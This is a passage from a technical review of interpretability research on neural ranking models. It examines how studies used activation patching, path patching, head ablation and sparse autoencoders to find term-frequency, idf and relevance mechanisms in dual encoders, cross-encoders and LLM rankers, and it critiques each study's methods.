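1. In the baseline run, the ranker scores the sentence with a filler word ("a") at the end.
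2. In the perturbed run, it scores the same sentence with "snowfall" at the end. The researchers save the output of every component.
3. In the patched run, it scores the baseline text again, but the researchers replace one component's output with the saved one. The later layers run as usual and produce a third score.

The filler keeps the two texts equally long. The result is the share of the gap between the first two scores that the copied values restore:

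$$\text{share restored}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{perturbed}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Suppose the baseline scores 90 and the extra "snowfall" raises the score to 94. Copying four different heads, one at a time, might give these results:

| Head copied | Patched score | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| A | 93 | 0.75 |
| B | 92 | 0.50 |
| C | 90 | 0 |
| D | 89 | −0.25 |

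The shares of A and B add up to more than 1. This can happen because researchers test each head alone, with the rest of the network there for it to act on. The measure also becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the extra word had raised the score from 90 to only 90.1, a patched score of 90.5 would count as a share of 5.

### Term frequency in a dual encoder

Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff studied TAS-B, a dual encoder with six layers of twelve heads, which computes its score from the vectors at the CLS marker. They looked for the components that make it follow TFC1, the axiom that more occurrences of a query term should raise the score. They added a query term to the top 100 documents for each of about 6,800 MS MARCO queries, then kept the 100 queries whose scores changed most, so their results describe the cases where the effect is strongest.

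The first experiment copied the whole vector of one kind of token at the start of each layer. Copying the added word and its earlier occurrences closed most of the gap in the early layers, while copying the CLS marker did so in layers 4 and 5, the last two (layers are numbered from 0). The model thus computes term frequency in earlier layers, and this information reaches the marker in layers 4 and 5.

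When they copied single heads, four had large effects: heads 0.9 (layer 0, head 9), 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8. Copying these heads restored more than the whole gap, and switching them off significantly lowered performance. Heads 0.9 and 1.6 mostly link the added word to its other occurrences. The researchers suggest that heads 2.3 and 3.8, which do not, combine the repetition signal with information from across the document.

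TAS-B processes the document without the query, so none of these heads has information about which words are query terms. Heads 0.9 and 1.6 presumably respond to any repeated word, and the comparison with the query's vector determines whether the repetition matters. The four heads had a large effect in the top-ranked tenth of the documents and almost none in the bottom tenth. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff conclude that the heads amplify existing signs of relevance. But the difference may also arise because the lowest-ranked documents more often lacked the added word, which would leave the heads no repetition to detect. Comparing high- and low-ranked documents that all contained the word before it was added would distinguish between the two explanations.

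### What later studies could reproduce

Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, found the same four heads when they added the word at the end of the document. When they added it at the beginning, no head had a large positive effect, and three of the four had the lowest values of any head. With Spanish and Chinese versions of MS MARCO, term frequency again reached the CLS marker in the later layers, but no head stood out.

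Van Marken and Petcu, in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, found that the original paper's code put the filler word in a different place than the paper describes. With the filler in the right place, head 3.8 no longer stood out, but the other three heads did. These three also had a negative effect when the word came first. Heads that only counted occurrences should not depend so much on the word's position, so the mechanism is narrower than "term frequency" suggests.

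The original study also ran the reverse test, replacing every occurrence of a query word with a filler, and found no important heads. Van Marken and Petcu explain that this result is unreliable because only 1,029 documents, about 10 per cent, contained the word. In the other pairs the two documents were identical, so there was no difference in score to restore.

They then added up to eleven copies of a word to test TFC2, the axiom that each further occurrence should add less to the score. An extra copy lowered the score in about 8 per cent of pairs at first and in 39 per cent by the end. After excluding these pairs, they found two pairs of heads whose effect grew logarithmically up to the fifth step, which they take as agreement with the axiom. I find this unconvincing because the curve shows each head's share of the gap, and the gap shrinks with every copy. A head's growing share therefore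 does not show how much it adds to the score.

Document length was even harder to test. Savolainen and colleagues found that adding one irrelevant word did not reliably lower the score, so they doubled each document's length by adding copies of "guantanamo" and compared the result with a version that had padding in the same place. Only the CLS marker in the later layers had any effect. But a document whose second half repeats a single word differs from an ordinary long document in much more than length.

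Researchers can run such tests on other rankers with *MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit that supports both dual encoders and cross-encoders. In their demonstration on TREC passages, several heads of a cross-encoder, mostly in the last layers, responded consistently to an added query term, while in the dual encoder the effect was spread over many heads. The four strong heads in TAS-B may therefore partly result from selecting queries with unusually large effects.

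### A BM25-like route through a cross-encoder

Activation patching shows that a head matters, but not which later components use its output. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, used path patching, which tests one connection at a time. They copied the output of a "sender" head into the baseline run, held all other components at their baseline values, and recomputed only the "receiver". They then reran the baseline text with the receiver's new value and measured the change in the score. Working backwards from the score, they traced a route through a twelve-layer cross-encoder based on MiniLM, a compact relative of BERT.

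| Component | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 13 heads in layers 0 to 8 | match each query word to the same or related words in the document | attention correlates with word similarity at 0.50, against 0.13 in other heads |
| Heads 8.10 and 9.11 | pass information about the rarer query words to the whole query | attention correlates with idf at 0.78 and 0.83 |
| Heads 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10 | collect the matches at the CLS marker, weighted by idf | attention correlates with idf at 0.88, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.21 |
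| One direction in the table of input vectors | stores idf | correlates with idf at −0.71, and editing it changes scores |

This route may explain why Wallat and colleagues could extract BM25 most easily from the middle layers of their BERT cross-encoders. In MiniLM, the matching happens in the lower and middle layers, and the marker collects the result in the eleventh layer (layer 10 when counting from 0). After that, the other tokens no longer have to carry the information. A probe alone could not have shown which heads produce the signal or which use it.

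The evidence is stronger for some components than for others. When Lu and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 13 matching heads with averages, the mean score of documents with an added query word dropped from 5.1 to −4.4, but they do not report the same test with 13 other heads. For repeated words, attention in most matching heads rose sharply at the first occurrence and only slightly afterwards, as in BM25. The heads' response to document length matches BM25 poorly. Adding irrelevant sentences increased attention to the document's words but lowered the score, and the researchers did not trace how the increase becomes a penalty.

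They also tested related words, for example by adding "Toronto" to a text about Quebec. The heads that mattered were almost exactly the same as for repeated query words (correlation 0.9996). However, they had chosen each related word from 20 candidates as the one closest to the query word in the ranker's own embeddings, so it was the one the ranker was most likely to treat like an exact match.

The most direct test concerned idf. For the query "computer science department number", they made one document by repeating "computer" and another by repeating "science". When they edited the input vectors to raise the stored idf of "computer", the first document's score rose, and when they lowered it, the score fell. Larger edits mostly had larger effects, with some reversals. Choi and colleagues had shown only that a probe can predict idf from BERT's input vectors. Here, changing the direction that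 encodes idf also changed the score, so this ranker probably uses idf as well as encoding it. Some doubt remains because the edit changes the word's vector in both the query and the document, so it may also affect how strongly the two match.

### How well the reconstructed formula fits

Lu and colleagues summarised the route in a formula and checked how well it predicts the cross-encoder's scores. For query word *i*, let $r_i$ be the stored idf and $M_i$ the attention from that word to the document, added up over the 13 matching heads with learned weights. Apart from a constant, the predicted score is

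$$\hat s=\sum_i\left(\beta_i r_i+\gamma_i M_i+\delta_i\,r_iM_i\right)$$

The last term corresponds to BM25's product of idf and term frequency. They fitted the weights separately for each query length, using 278,194 query–document pairs from 12 collections, and tested the formula on a fifth of the data.

| Measure | Formula | BM25 | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the cross-encoder's scores (median) | .84 | .46 | .00 |
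| Rank correlation with its ordering (median) | .76 | .46 | .00 |
| nDCG@10 (mean) | .451 | .527 | .350 |

A correlation of .84 means the formula explains about 71 per cent of the variance in the scores. Part of this could come from differences between queries, because $r_i$ depends only on the query. The rank correlation seems to compare documents within one query's list, so it is better evidence that the formula captures something about matching.

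The researchers also report 88.4 per cent agreement in nDCG with the cross-encoder, whose mean nDCG was .510. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because the lists contained only BM25's top ten documents and even a poor ordering of them did fairly well. By the same calculation, random features reach 69 per cent and BM25 reaches 103.

Random numbers are also a weak baseline for the two correlations, because many of a ranker's internal values probably correlate with its output. Attention from 13 other heads would have been a fairer baseline. Fitting the formula without the product $r_iM_i$ would have tested whether the ranker multiplies the two quantities as BM25 does. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that other word-weighting formulas rest on similar ideas and that they did not analyse the MLPs. They have good evidence that the ranker combines word matches with word rarity, but "BM25"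 may be too specific a name for this computation.

### Language models that judge relevance

Adding a single word seldom makes an irrelevant passage relevant, so Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, swapped the whole passage. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, without tuning it for ranking, whether a passage answers a query. For each of 100 queries, they used one relevant passage and one non-relevant passage from BM25's results. They then copied components from the run with the relevant passage into the other run and measured how far this moved the output from "no" to "yes".

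In the earliest layers, the MLP outputs at the passage's tokens had the largest effect. The instruction's tokens mattered more in the middle layers, and the last token mattered more from layer 15 on. Liu and colleagues interpret this as three stages, in which the model takes in the texts, processes them according to the instruction, and then produces the answer. They found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

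The method almost guarantees the early effect, because copying the first layer's output at every passage token largely replaces the non-relevant passage with the relevant one in the input to later layers. The result shows where the passage's content enters the model, but not where the model computes its relevance. The copying also changes topic, wording and names at once, so the result cannot be tied to any particular ability.

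They then switched off the most important heads for each type of token by replacing each head's output with an average. In the table, F1 measures the model's yes-or-no judgements of single passages, and nDCG@10 measures how well it reorders BM25's top 20 results when it scores them one by one.

| Heads switched off | F1 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | .91 | .62 |
| 80 random heads | .91 | .60 |
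| Top 20 for the passage | .90 | .60 |
| Top 20 for the query | .81 | .58 |
| Top 20 for the instruction | .78 | .59 |
| Top 20 for the last token | .55 | .56 |
| All four groups | .47 | .51 |

BM25's ranking scores .51, so without these 80 heads (of 1,024) the model no longer improves on BM25. The comparison with random heads makes this stronger evidence than most ablations provide. Still, the largest loss comes from switching off heads at the last token, and a prominent head there, in layer 31, pushes the output directly towards "yes" or "no". Switching off such heads might harm any yes-or-no task. Testing the altered model on unrelated questions would show how much of the loss is specific to relevance.

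Perlman and colleagues restored or removed the attention updates of single layers in RankLlama 7B, a language model trained for ranking. Layers 14 and 29 had the largest effects. In a second RankLlama, trained on longer documents, the most important layers were roughly 7 to 16, close to the range the team had found for passages.

### Components that hide each other's effects

Switching off the top 20 heads for the passage did hardly more harm than switching off 80 random heads (an F1 of .90 against .91, with the same nDCG@10). Liu and colleagues suggest that other components hold the same information and serve as backups. Backups are a general problem for tests of single components. Suppose an added query word raises a score from 90 to 94, and either of two heads can pass on the signal. The table shows the score after each of two tests on head A.

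| How the heads work | Copy A into the baseline run | Switch A off in the perturbed run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 94 (all restored) | 94 (nothing lost) |
| Both heads are needed | 90 (nothing restored) | 90 (all lost) |

When either of two attention heads is enough for a task, switching off one wrongly suggests that it does nothing. When both are needed, copying only one head's output into another run gives the same false impression. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines this problem in GPT-2, using a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. The usual measure for single heads ranks the backup heads and one of the main heads too low. Researchers had discovered the backup heads by switching off groups of heads.

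Averaging over queries can hide some useful heads. For example, a head that detects dates might matter a great deal for a few queries but have almost no effect on average. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) selects heads separately for each query because the useful ones can differ.

Some new rerankers score candidates directly from selected attention heads. *Re³Rank* (2026) has a language model write out its reasoning, then scores each candidate by the attention that a few heads direct from the reasoning to that candidate. Versions built on Qwen3 did better than 11 other rerankers on nine benchmarks. *HeadRank* (2026) criticises earlier methods of this kind for choosing heads by rules of thumb, which can leave candidates with nearly equal scores when the list is long. These systems show that a few heads can supply enough information for a good ranking,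 but, like a successful probe, they do not establish that the model's own answer depends on those heads.

### Steering a retriever with sparse features

Single heads and neurons often respond to many things at once, so some researchers look for more interpretable units with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each embedding from a few of them:

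$$\hat x=b+\sum_j c_jw_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of feature *j*, $c_j$ is its strength, and at most *k* of the strengths are nonzero. In *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of BGE, a dual encoder. With *k* = 128, the rebuilt embeddings retrieved almost as well as the originals on MS MARCO (a mean reciprocal rank of .346 against .361) and somewhat worse on other collections (.341 against .370).

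They had a language model describe the features, then changed a feature's strength to steer the search. For the query "What is the primary focus of a university education?", amplifying a feature described as "employment, salary, wages, jobs, bonuses" raised the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three. Amplifying a feature for growth and learning raised the number of documents on that theme from three to five.

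In a larger experiment, they took the feature most active in each query and amplified it in the relevant documents. Mean reciprocal rank rose to a perfect 1.0. But this follows almost directly from the formula for the score. If *u* is the query's vector and *v* the document's, adding δ times a feature's direction *w* gives

$$u\cdot(v+\delta w)=u\cdot v+\delta\,(u\cdot w)$$

As long as *u*·*w* is positive, a large enough δ moves the chosen document to the top of the ranking, whatever the feature means. The researchers also had to know which documents were relevant before they could alter them. The university example is more informative because the description predicted which documents would rise. However, it involves only a handful of documents. Kang and colleagues call the relationship between features and retrieval correlational.

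Two newer studies extend the approach. *Xetrieval* (2026) builds a dictionary of features shared by queries and documents, with a short description of each, to explain why a query and a document match. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) trains an autoencoder for every layer of a retriever and tracks which features change when words are added to a query. It then uses some of these features to steer the query's representation.

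### Linguistic abilities beyond term matching

The studies that trace components of rankers cover term frequency, word rarity, document length and matches between related words. None traces how a ranker uses names, coreference, syntax or negation. MiniLM's matching of related words comes closest to a linguistic ability, but it reflects relatedness more than synonymy. For example, "Toronto" is related to "Quebec", but a page about one rarely answers a query about the other.

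Patching can in principle be used to study more than term matching. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) uses it to study the attention heads that general language models use to represent and retrieve singular and plural entities. For rankers, the paragraph pairs in *NevIR* would be a good starting point, since the two paragraphs differ mainly in a negation and each has its own query. Researchers could take the pairs that a cross-encoder ranks correctly, copy one head's output at a time from one paragraph's run into the other's, and see which heads change the score in opposite directions for the two queries. They would first have to align the tokens, because a negation often changes a paragraph's length.
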